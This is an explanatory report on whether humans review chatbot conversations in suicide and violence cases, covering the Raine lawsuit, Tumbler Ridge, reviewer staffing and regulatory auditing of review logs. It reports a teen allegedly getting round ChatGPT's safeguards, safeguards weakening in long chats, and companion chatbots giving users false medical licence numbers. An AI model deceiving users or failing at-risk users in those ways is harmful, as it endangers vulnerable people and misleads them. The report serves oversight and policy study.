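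The reviewer would then have needed someone to contact. A feature like Trusted Contact would have required Rottenberg to name someone in advance, and she was hiding how bad things were from everyone she was likely to name. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention specialist, points out that a user can also switch to an account with no contact. Wilcox would like a trained person to join the conversation and ask what is going on, which is a form of human takeover that doesn't require a relative's phone number.

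Rottenberg already had a therapist, whom a clinical tool like Grow's coach would have alerted if Rottenberg had told it about her suicidal thoughts. But someone who keeps such thoughts from her therapist may also keep them from a chatbot that reports to the therapist. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her and "might be alive today", though her daughter might also have kept just as much to herself.

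### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages to human reviewers, but chose not to do so for suicide and self-harm.

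In a court filing, OpenAI calls Raine's death a tragedy "not caused by ChatGPT", Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argues he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about flattery and safety.

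Raine's family and OpenAI disagree about what caused his death, but their accounts of what ChatGPT detected are similar. The family alleges that it repeatedly detected signs of trouble, and it must have done so if, as OpenAI reportedly says, it directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI's reported defence relies on what the chatbot told him, not on anything an employee did. On either account, the software appears to have detected the danger without human involvement.

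If the family's figures are right, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 23 highest-scoring messages would have finished in less than four hours. But the number of reviewers OpenAI would have needed depends on how many other users' messages scored as high, and the figures don't show that.

The reviewer also wouldn't have needed to be fast. Joan's conversation lasted little more than an hour, but Raine's flagged messages went on for months, so even someone who read them once a week might have had time to reach his parents. Waiting for a flag on the last night would have been much riskier. The family alleges that the software scored the final image he uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, at 0% for self-harm risk.

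A person reading the flagged messages together might have seen through a cover story that worked on the chatbot, although people can be fooled too. Another reason to have someone read the whole conversation is that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, as OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post on the day the family sued. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

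OpenAI launched parental alerts five months after Raine's death. They might have helped if his account had been linked to a parent's, because his account had the kind of long history that seemed to trigger alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test.

The case has not reached trial. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* confirms the San Francisco court will handle pretrial work for all of them. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the family's allegations are true.

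### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest case in which people at a company saw danger but did not escalate it involved violence to others. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI says its efforts to detect abuse identified the shooter's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, and banned the account. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP has confirmed OpenAI got in touch after the attack.

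The details of the internal debate come from the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Journal's report that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police and management decided against it. The Standard adds that some of the employees thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged leaders to act.

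The software flagged the account and people read the messages, so more sensitive software or a larger review team would have changed nothing here. Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, power was the most clearly missing, since the employees who wanted to call the police apparently needed management's approval.

OpenAI's policy was to alert the authorities only if the risk was imminent, because it thought that reporting more people could cause unintended harm. That worry is reasonable, since a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was only venting or writing fiction. The attack came eight months after the review, so the judgement that the risk wasn't imminent may have been correct, but the policy still kept the police from learning of the danger.

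The same policy would work badly for suicide. Joan wrote that she couldn't see a reason to still be here next month, and a reviewer looking only for imminent danger might close her case. Calling the police is often the wrong response to a message like hers, but a reviewer could talk to her or contact someone she trusts long before the danger was imminent. Banning her account would take away the one place where she had said anything, and the company would no longer see what she wrote.

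Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI said it had already changed its policy and would have referred the messages to the police under the new rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It promised further steps to satisfy the Canadian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). A lower threshold for referral should catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

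British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the government's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That depends on what the police would have done with the messages and whether it would still have mattered eight months later.

Outsiders also can't yet judge how reasonable OpenAI's decision was, because they haven't read what its employees read. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history. Outsiders may soon be able to read the conversations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a judge in California had ordered them made public.

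In another case, the two sides disagree about when OpenAI learned of a danger to others. A woman sued the company in April 2026, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports OpenAI's claim that it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first told of the situation. Her lawyer, who also represents the Raines, says OpenAI had refused to act for months. If her lawyer is right, the failure resembles the one at Tumbler Ridge. A dated record of who at OpenAI read what would settle much of the dispute.

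### What individual cases cannot show

Rottenberg's death shows that a referral to a crisis line doesn't always keep someone safe, and Tumbler Ridge shows that human review doesn't always lead to action. But cases like these can't establish how often either failure happens.

We can't infer from a handful of known deaths what happened to all the other users who told ChatGPT they were thinking of suicide, partly because such cases come to light largely by chance. Reiley learned of her daughter's conversations only because a friend asked for the laptop, and Raine's parents discovered his by searching his devices after he died. Other families may never look, or may not be able to unlock the phone. Successes are even harder to see. Someone who called 988 because ChatGPT suggested it, and felt better by morning, has no reason to sue or talk to a reporter.

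Lawsuits are also a biased source, because lawyers choose which clients to represent and which messages to quote, and they have good reason to sue the biggest company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits that state attorneys general announced in one day in October. ChatGPT may be involved in so many cases only because far more people use it, so the number of cases is poor evidence that it is more dangerous than its competitors.

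The suits are more useful for showing what kinds of people a safeguard might miss. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of the coordinated cases. Five are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involve minors, so alerts to parents could have helped in at most two.

Individual cases also can't show whether a reviewer would have changed the outcome. Suppose a call from a trained person would have prevented one in five such deaths. After five deaths without a call, each family could reasonably believe that a call would have saved their relative, and the company could argue in each case that it would have made no difference, but nobody could tell which death was preventable. Measuring how much reviewers help requires comparing large groups of similar users with and without human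 review.

Hindsight makes the reviewers' job look easier than it was. Anyone who reads Rottenberg's log today knows how it ended, and so which lines to take seriously. The OpenAI employees who read the attacker's messages in June 2025 didn't know what would happen, and they had presumably seen other violent messages that weren't followed by violence. A fairer test would mix conversations that ended badly with similar ones that didn't, hide the endings, and ask reviewers which users they would have tried to reach.

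## Who could do the reviewing, and whether users accept it

Joan's messages could go to her own therapist, a clinician or moderator at the chatbot company, a peer supporter, or a crisis line. A friend she had named in advance could be notified without seeing the messages. The table compares what is typical for each, though training, contracts and local law vary.

| Reviewer | Competence with suicidal risk | Available at night | Knows the user | Legal duties | Conflicts of interest |
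|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's therapist | High | Rarely | Better than any other professional | Duty of care and confidentiality | Fear of liability; often unpaid for the time |
| Clinician employed by the provider | High | If the company pays for night shifts | From the transcript | Licensing rules and company policy | The employer wants low costs and continued use |
| Trained non-clinical moderator | Can apply a checklist; probably weaker on hints | If the company pays for night shifts | From the transcript | Mainly company policy | As above, with no professional code to cite when objecting |
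| Peer supporter | Personal experience; training varies | Depends on who is online | From what the user has posted | Few beyond the platform's rules | May be struggling too |
| Crisis-line counsellor | Trained for this conversation | Yes | Hardly at all | The line's rules, including when to send help | Few, apart from pressure to reach the next caller |
| Relative or friend | Usually none | Perhaps asleep | Often very well | Usually none towards another adult | May be part of the problem |

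The people who know Joan are probably asleep at midnight, so a service could have a counsellor who doesn't know her talk to her that night and her therapist follow up in the morning. But KFF's survey suggests that many users would have no professional to follow up with them.

Togetherall's *AI in digital mental health* describes an online community whose members support one another anonymously while more than 50 licensed clinicians moderate around the clock. If each clinician works 40 hours a week, an average of about 12 would be on duty at a time. Togetherall competes with chatbots and gives no figures on what its clinicians miss. Still, it has professionals who can step in when a conversation turns dangerous, which Koko's peer supporters may have lacked.

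Non-clinical moderators are the easiest to hire, and they might do well with a concrete checklist like Bentley's, though that study tested only clinicians. A moderator could close obvious false alarms and pass everything else, including doubtful messages like Joan's, to a clinician.

### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

Professional guidance mostly assumes that the responsible human is a clinician. The American Psychological Association (APA) published ethical guidance on AI for psychologists in 2025. Ethical Psychology's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) summarises it as a duty to put patient safety first, protect privacy and stay competent when using AI. Scult and colleagues cite the guidance for its emphasis on substantive clinician oversight, but argue that reading every reply is the wrong way to provide it.

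In November, the American Psychological Association (2025) issued a separate health advisory on consumer products. It warns that most chatbots and wellness apps people use for mental health were never meant to provide treatment and often lack adequate safety protocols. It asks developers, policymakers, clinicians, caregivers and users to act.

The Australian Psychological Society's practice guidelines are stricter and make psychologists fully responsible for any output their technology generates. That is reasonable for a draft report, which a psychologist can read before signing. But a chatbot that talks to twenty clients overnight produces hundreds of messages, and the psychologist would be responsible for all of them, perhaps without having read any.

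Newer guidance hasn't settled who should be on duty. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy observed in 2026 that a model can have every word a patient has said and still have "nothing at stake in what happens next". The clinical guide *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* recommends explicit procedures for suicidal thoughts and other crises, but leaves each service to decide who answers an alert and how quickly.

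Clinicians support human oversight in principle, but they may not be willing to provide it themselves. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that clinicians accept AI more readily when a professional keeps control. Clinicians were keenest on help with paperwork and most cautious about AI that talks to patients or responds to crises, which are the tasks where a chatbot needs supervising. They also asked whether the patient, the clinician, the organisation or the developer would be responsible for any harm.

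Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, interviewed 23 clinicians, most of them Australian. The clinicians rated the statement that chatbots available around the clock would benefit clients an average of 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. But after watching a demonstration in which a user wrote about feeling suicidal, one clinician asked, "who gets flagged to follow up on that?"

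Many therapists will have to deal with chatbots even if they don't want to supervise one. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports an APA survey in which 77% of US psychologists said they had patients who used AI, though not always for mental health. The psychiatrist Sabet-Sharghi (2026), in *AI assisted therapy*, argues that therapists should regularly go over patients' AI work with them in person. No one has to work overnight, and the therapist can correct bad advice within days. This would not have helped Joan on Tuesday night, but her therapist could have read her whole conversation at her next appointment, including the parts about her sleep and her sister.

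### An alert at 3 a.m.

The most detailed evidence on how alerts affect therapists comes from a questionnaire platform that clinics in Alberta, Canada, used with people aged 15 to 24. If a young person reported suicidal thoughts, the platform displayed helplines. If their answers exceeded a threshold set by the clinic, it also notified the clinician and kept the flag up until the clinician had contacted them. *Using Digital Mental Health and Measurement-Based Care With Youth Experiencing Suicidal Thoughts* (Norman, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 clinicians who had used the platform.

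The clinics told staff not to check the platform or respond outside working hours, but many kept checking. One clinician described the distress of learning on a Monday or Tuesday that someone had been suicidal since Friday night. Another said they would call someone who had been flagged even on a day off, and had spent some nights worrying about them. During working hours, a clinician with 20 patients booked had no time to call another.

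The clinicians also worried about liability. One had judged a client stable at an appointment, then received a high-risk score from the same client, apparently on a Friday with little time left to respond. The clinician called it "a real moral dilemma" to have the information and be partly responsible for it.

Suppose Joan's therapist, in the United States, gets an alert at 3 a.m. and reads it at 8 a.m., after Joan has come to harm. To win a malpractice claim, her family would generally have to show that the therapist owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonable therapist would have done, and that this caused the harm. The duty is easy to establish, so the dispute would be over whether a reasonable therapist reads alerts at 3 a.m. Much would depend on what the therapist had promised and whether Joan knew that nobody was reading at night.

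A therapist who saw the alert at 3 a.m. and did not respond would be much harder to defend than one who never saw it, so therapists have a legal reason not to check. Some of the Alberta clinicians had removed work email from their phones or wanted to, though their reason was to protect their private lives.

The therapist might not be the only defendant. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in Behavioral Health Business, says it is very uncertain how malpractice liability would be divided between the user of an AI tool, the organisation that deployed it and the developer. A court might blame the clinic for having no night cover, or the developer if the software had sent so many false alarms that the therapist had stopped believing them.

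The best-known American case on therapists' duties wouldn't help Joan's family much, because it concerns danger to people other than the patient. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes the case. In 1969, a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist with good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

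Courts will probably decide case by case whether AI companies have a similar duty, depending on what the company knew, according to Lawfare. Human review adds to that knowledge. OpenAI has used a disclosure threshold similar to the professional one, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". But KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) points out that clinicians make such decisions within a wider set of duties, including protecting privacy and acting in the patient's interest. A company does not take on those duties by adopting a similar threshold.

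An American therapist generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, and states differ on when a therapist may or must break confidentiality. If Joan wrote from a hotel in another state, her therapist could probably call to check on her without legal risk, but might not be able to keep treating her there. A company whose clinicians review users in fifty states faces the same problem on a larger scale if the work counts as care. The company can try to avoid this by calling the work safety moderation, but users may then lose the protection of a professional relationship.

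The Alberta clinicians wanted a dedicated crisis team to handle alerts, or a local crisis service to take those that came outside working hours. Clinicians in an earlier study of computerised therapy, *Tips and Traps*, suggested sending each alert to several colleagues to cover nights and staff leave. That worked for one clinician in Alberta, whose colleagues responded to a client while the clinician was away. Sending alerts to several people could fail if everyone assumed that somebody else had called, so a service would need to name one person for each shift.

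### Whether there are enough people

Clinicians are already scarce. *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, 2025) counts about 104,000 US psychologists with doctorates and 154,000 mental health counsellors. The average wait for behavioural health services is 48 days. The agency projects that by 2038, even if patterns of care stay the same, the country will have only 48% of the psychologists and 55% of the counsellors it needs.

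About 137 million Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* calculates that ending those shortages would take 6,800 more practitioners. Reviewing ChatGPT's flagged conversations at the second of the four thresholds described earlier would take more than twice that many people. The comparison is only a guide to scale, because ChatGPT's users are spread around the world. Still, it suggests that a company hiring clinicians for all its reviewing could noticeably worsen access to therapy.

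Having therapists review their own clients' conversations spreads out the work but doesn't eliminate it. If a client has three conversations a week and each takes ten minutes to read, the therapist spends half an hour a week reading for that client, more than half the length of a typical session. Unless somebody pays for that time, the therapist will have to read in the evenings or take time from other clients' care.

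Crisis lines have the right training and are open all night, but they are short of staff too. In *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders at 159 of the 206 centres that answer 988. Of the 144 leaders who answered the staffing question, 71% said their centre was understaffed. Among all the leaders surveyed, 89% had difficulty getting the resources to hire. AJMC (2026) reports that centres have between one and 309 counsellors, with an average of 34. Centres that offered remote work found recruiting easier, which is encouraging because reviewers would mostly read and type.

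988 has recently received close to 700,000 contacts in many months, or roughly 160,000 a week, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). If a tenth of the 1.2 million people OpenAI estimated to be at risk each week were in the United States, and a quarter of those accepted an offer to connect them to 988, the line would receive 30,000 more contacts a week, an increase of almost a fifth. Many of these people would probably rather type than talk. GAO, which audits federal agencies, found that texts to 988 rose by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, and that the share of texts and chats answered fluctuated.

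KFF also cites a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than expected in the years after 988 launched. Other things changed in those years, so 988 may not have caused the whole difference, but this is stronger evidence that lives were saved than any chatbot company has published about its reviewers. The finding is a good argument for connecting users to 988, and for making companies that do so pay for the extra counsellors. Twelve states already fund 988 partly through a fee on phone lines.

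Crisis counsellors also need to know what help is available nearby. In May 2026, the share of 988 calls answered within the caller's state or district ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island. The rest went to national backup centres, whose counsellors may know less about local services. A chatbot company's reviewers would have the same difficulty with nearly every user, because they would be reading messages from everywhere.

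### The strain of reading distress all day

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said that reviewing disturbing posts had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't measure how much harm the work caused. Many of those moderators also looked at images of violence, so their experience may differ from that of someone reading about despair.

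The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis cites a 2023 survey of 750 behavioural health professionals in which 93% had experienced burnout and 62% had experienced it severely. Estimates of burnout from before the pandemic ranged from 21% to 67%. Low pay and large caseloads contribute to burnout, as do distressing stories, so these figures can't be applied directly to reviewers who only read conversations.

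Crisis-line work is closer to reviewing emotional-support chatbot conversations. In the survey by Matthews and colleagues, leaders at 126 of 159 centres (79%) reported difficulty keeping staff. The Veterans Crisis Line lost 18% of its responders in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

Reviewing flagged conversations may be harder to bear than answering calls. At the ChatGPT threshold where 55% of flags are correct, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each conversation for 30 hours a week would read conversations from about a hundred people with signs of suicidal planning or intent every week. Several of the Alberta clinicians valued being able to reach someone in trouble despite losing sleep, and one called it "such a gift". A reviewer for a system like Trusted Contact has much of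 the worry but little of that reward, because they never speak to the people in trouble and may never learn what happened to them.

Better software could make reviewers' work harder. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, which are the easy conversations, so a larger share of the people left to review are in despair. If a company uses all the savings to shrink the team, each remaining reviewer will have a harder job. It could instead spend some of the savings on shorter shifts, other duties between reviews, and feedback on how users fared.

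### What users say they want

Patients like the general idea of human oversight. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, participants were open to AI that tracks symptoms or supports clinicians, but wanted final clinical decisions to stay under human supervision. People who want a human to make those decisions may well not want one to read their private conversations with a chatbot.

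Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who used AI chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant rated how four of nine privacy controls would individually change their willingness to use a hypothetical new chatbot. The option to delete conversations or a whole account raised willingness most, although participants often doubted that the company would erase everything.

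Two of the nine controls would make oversight harder, although none was about human readers. The control that users valued most would let them erase the record that a reviewer, or an inspector checking on the reviewer, needs to read. Another, using the chatbot without an account, would leave a company with no way to contact the user. Participants also said a second login step would protect them but make them less willing to use the chatbot, partly because of the extra effort when they are upset. A consent form for human review might put people off for the same reason, so it belongs at sign-up.

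All of these findings are attitudes stated by people who already confide in chatbots. People who avoid chatbots because they fear that someone will read their messages weren't eligible, and participants may behave differently when they are upset.

Interviews give a better idea of what bothers people. Carrotte, Bellairs‐Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the ‘Silence Between Sessions’*, interviewed eight young Australians who had used digital tools to manage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, along with nine professionals. The interviews took place in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. One young person found online chat "way less confronting" than talking. The young people feared data breaches, worried about who might see what they wrote, and wanted a say in when anyone shared it. Many hadn't read the terms of the tools they used, so mentioning human review in those terms would be a weak form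 of consent.

### Whether people say less when someone may read it

The Alberta study comes closer to showing how users behave, but it relies on what clinicians noticed. The researchers didn't interview the young people or analyse their answers. Clinicians reported that some young people changed their answers or stopped using the platform after it flagged them. They thought that some were uncomfortable seeing their results and others were afraid their parents would find out.

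Some clinicians believed that other young people did the opposite, exaggerating suicidal thoughts to get a faster response. One said they used the platform "like a bat signal". Another pointed out that the platform might be the only place where a young person felt able to say they were in crisis. In most of the interviews, clinicians said they had learned more from the platform about their clients' suicidal thoughts, including those of clients they hadn't known were suicidal.

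Expecting someone to read their messages can therefore make people say less or more, probably depending on who the reader is and what the reader does next. Young people on the platform knew that a clinician they had met would contact them. A ChatGPT user would expect a stranger to read the messages and perhaps alert someone else, which seems more likely to discourage honesty. Grow's experience shows that many people will use a chatbot even when their therapists can usually read the transcripts, but it can't show what they leave out or whether they use another app when they feel worst. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could switch apps and say that, in their experience, clients appreciate a supervised tool, but they give no figures.

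In *Automated Monitoring of Suicidal Adolescents’ Digital Media Use*, clinicians worried about their liability for alerts that arrived at all hours and considered sending them to parents instead. Some expected adolescents to resist, and the group settled on alerting the adolescents themselves, with advice from their own safety plans. This protects privacy and spares clinicians from having to respond around the clock, but it relies on suicidal teenagers to act on the alerts.

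Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which worries about confidentiality and hospitalization kept young people from talking about suicide. A visit from the police could well frighten them more, but none of these studies measured how many users hold back for fear of one. OpenAI's threshold for disclosure concerns harm to others, so the company wouldn't have sent officers to Joan, but a user who has read about Tumbler Ridge may not know that.

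Giving chatbot conversations the confidentiality of therapy, an idea OpenAI's founder has raised, wouldn't remove the fear entirely. The law professor Ryan Calo notes in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that such protection doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending. Companies could at least tell users exactly what leads to a call and who makes it. Joan might write more freely if she knew that talk of suicide could lead to a phone call from a counsellor but never a visit from the police. To make that promise, a company would have to accept that some users in immediate danger wouldn't answer the phone and that nobody would be sent to help them.

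## How a regulator could check that a human is there

A company that promises its users a call from a counsellor may have a full team on duty, one exhausted person, or nobody. Joan couldn't tell which until the night she needed the call. A regulator could, but most of the laws described so far give officials little evidence to check, because they don't require the company to keep a record of who read what.

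### What officials can already demand

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigate any suspected violation. After a hearing, the department can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Therapists must approve AI-drafted treatment plans, but they don't have to record when they read the plans or for how long.

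The department's head said enforcement would start from complaints, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. That may work when a chatbot claims to be a therapist, since the client sees the claim. But a client whose therapist approved a treatment plan without reading it has no reason to complain, because the plan looks the same as one the therapist read.

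Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), the state's health division can investigate a company and sue it for up to $15,000 per violation. A therapist who doesn't check notes compiled by AI is guilty of unprofessional conduct and answers to a licensing board. The board would have to prove that nobody checked the notes, and Nevada doesn't require a log of these checks.

Neither state defines what counts as a single violation. In Illinois, if every conversation counts, a thousand of them could cost a company $10 million. If the whole product counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $10,000, which would pay a $50-an-hour reviewer for 200 hours. Moen lists lower maximum fines of $2,500 in Utah and $5,000 in Tennessee. Utah's law may still be more useful to an inspector, because a company that wants the legal defence must file its safety policy, which officials can compare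 with what the company does.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The report may include "only the information listed", and the list omits the number of reviewers and how long users waited for one.

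An earlier version of the bill would have given officials more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts. Comparing that count with the number of referrals would have shown how often the software detected suicidal thoughts without referring the user for help. The final law drops both requirements, but it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A lawyer in such a case can demand internal records that the Office of Suicide Prevention will not see.

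Newer laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require companies to have escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. An official could ask who receives an escalated case, and at what hours.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has come closest to asking who reads the conversations. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, according to Tech Policy Press's *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to state under oath how many employees work on safety and monitoring, whether it detects harm through software, human review or complaints,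 and what credentials the people mainly involved have.

A company could answer all of this truthfully and reveal very little. If two psychologists read ten transcripts a month, the company could report that it uses human review and that its reviewers have excellent credentials. The FTC didn't specifically ask how many conversations each person reads or how soon. The orders are for a study, not an enforcement case, and the agency doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, covered in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), are about a different subject.

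China's regulators have the widest powers, as described in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company must assess its own safety before launch and again once it reaches the user thresholds mentioned earlier. The assessment must cover how the company identifies and responds to users in extreme situations. Provincial officials review these assessments on paper each year. If a company has not done one, they can order it and inspect the site. App stores must check that the assessment exists before they list the app.

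The top fine is RMB 200,000, or about $30,000, and applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. At $50 an hour, that would keep one person on duty at all times for less than four weeks, though it would last longer at Chinese wages. Regulators can also stop the service, which is a greater threat to big companies.

| Authority | What it can obtain | Would this show who read a conversation? | Maximum penalty |
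|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois professional regulator | Whatever its investigation finds | Only if somebody happened to keep records | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada health division and licensing boards | Whatever their investigations find | Only if somebody happened to keep records | $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for therapists |
| California Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly referral counts and descriptions of protocols | No | None that the office can impose; injured users can sue |
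| FTC, through its 2025 orders | Sworn answers on monitoring, staff and credentials | Not for any particular conversation | None, since the orders are for a study |
| China's provincial internet regulators | Safety assessments; sometimes a site inspection | Possibly, if inspectors ask | RMB 200,000 and an order to stop the service |

### Enforcement so far

No fine under the Illinois act seems to have been made public. In the best-known American case, Pennsylvania relied on a much older kind of law, suing the company behind the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a court to stop the practice. Under the state's medical law, officials don't have to show that anyone was hurt. The court doesn't appear to have ruled, and the company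 has since gone bankrupt.

A month after the suit, the news organisation Spotlight PA ran the same test on other sites. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when the reporter asked for one.

Chinese officials have acted faster, but mostly against other problems. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) describes what happened after the newspaper's reporters tested several companion apps that spring and found sexual content and a teenage mode that users could skip with one tap. Local officials in Hangzhou had the app EchoMe taken down until it fixed the problems. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service. A campaign in Shanghai removed 14,000 AI characters and agents that broke the rules, and on 20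 July the national regulator announced its own campaign against vulgar characters.

None of this enforcement was about whether anyone helps a user in crisis. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom the newspaper interviewed, thinks a duty to help will be hard to enforce because regulators haven't set a measurable threshold for when a user's emotions require a human to step in. An inspector can recognise a sexual image, but can't easily say that a company should have acted at Joan's 11.20 message rather than at 11.45.

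In both countries, though, reporters with no legal powers found violations in a few days by posing as users. Inspectors could test for human review the same way, and by making two checks on the company's records.

### Records of who reviewed what

A regulator could start by requiring a log with one line for each review. Each line would give the reviewer's name and licence number, the decision, and how much of the conversation the reviewer had open. It would also show when the user's message arrived, when the reviewer opened it, when the reviewer decided, and when the reply went out. The log would not need to include the text of the conversation.

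These times would show which form of oversight a company has. Suppose the log shows that the chatbot sent its warm reply four seconds after Joan's 11.20 message and a reviewer approved it at 11.24. The company may call this "approval before sending", but it is live monitoring, and Joan had already read the reply when the reviewer approved it.

An inspector would then compare the log with records that other people keep or that are harder to falsify. Each licence number should appear in the state's register under the same name, and after Pennsylvania no inspector should accept a number without checking it. A genuine number can also belong to a therapist who has never heard of the company, so the inspector should phone a few of the listed therapists. The rota should show the reviewers on shift at the times in the log, and payroll records, or invoices for contractors, should show that the company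 paid for those hours. If a reviewer approved 300 messages during a week when payroll records show they were on holiday, another person or a program was using their login.

A dishonest company could write the log after learning of the inspection. To prevent this, the regulator could require the company to send it a digital fingerprint of that day's log each night. A program calculates this short string of characters from the file, and changing a single entry would produce a different string. The regulator wouldn't receive the log itself, but could later confirm that the company hadn't rewritten it.

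A fingerprint can't reveal entries that were false when the company made them. For example, a script can click "approve" under a therapist's name, or ten people can share one account. Private interviews with reviewers are probably the best remedy, because it is easier to fake a spreadsheet than to persuade twenty employees to tell the same lie. In the Tumbler Ridge case, outsiders learned about OpenAI's internal debate from press reports about its employees, not from a filing.

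### Whether there was time to read

Even from a genuine log, a regulator can sometimes tell that the reviewers didn't have enough time to do the work. Twenty reviewers who each work six hours a day have 7,200 minutes in total. If the log contains 40,000 approvals for that day, they had an average of 11 seconds for each, assuming they took no breaks.

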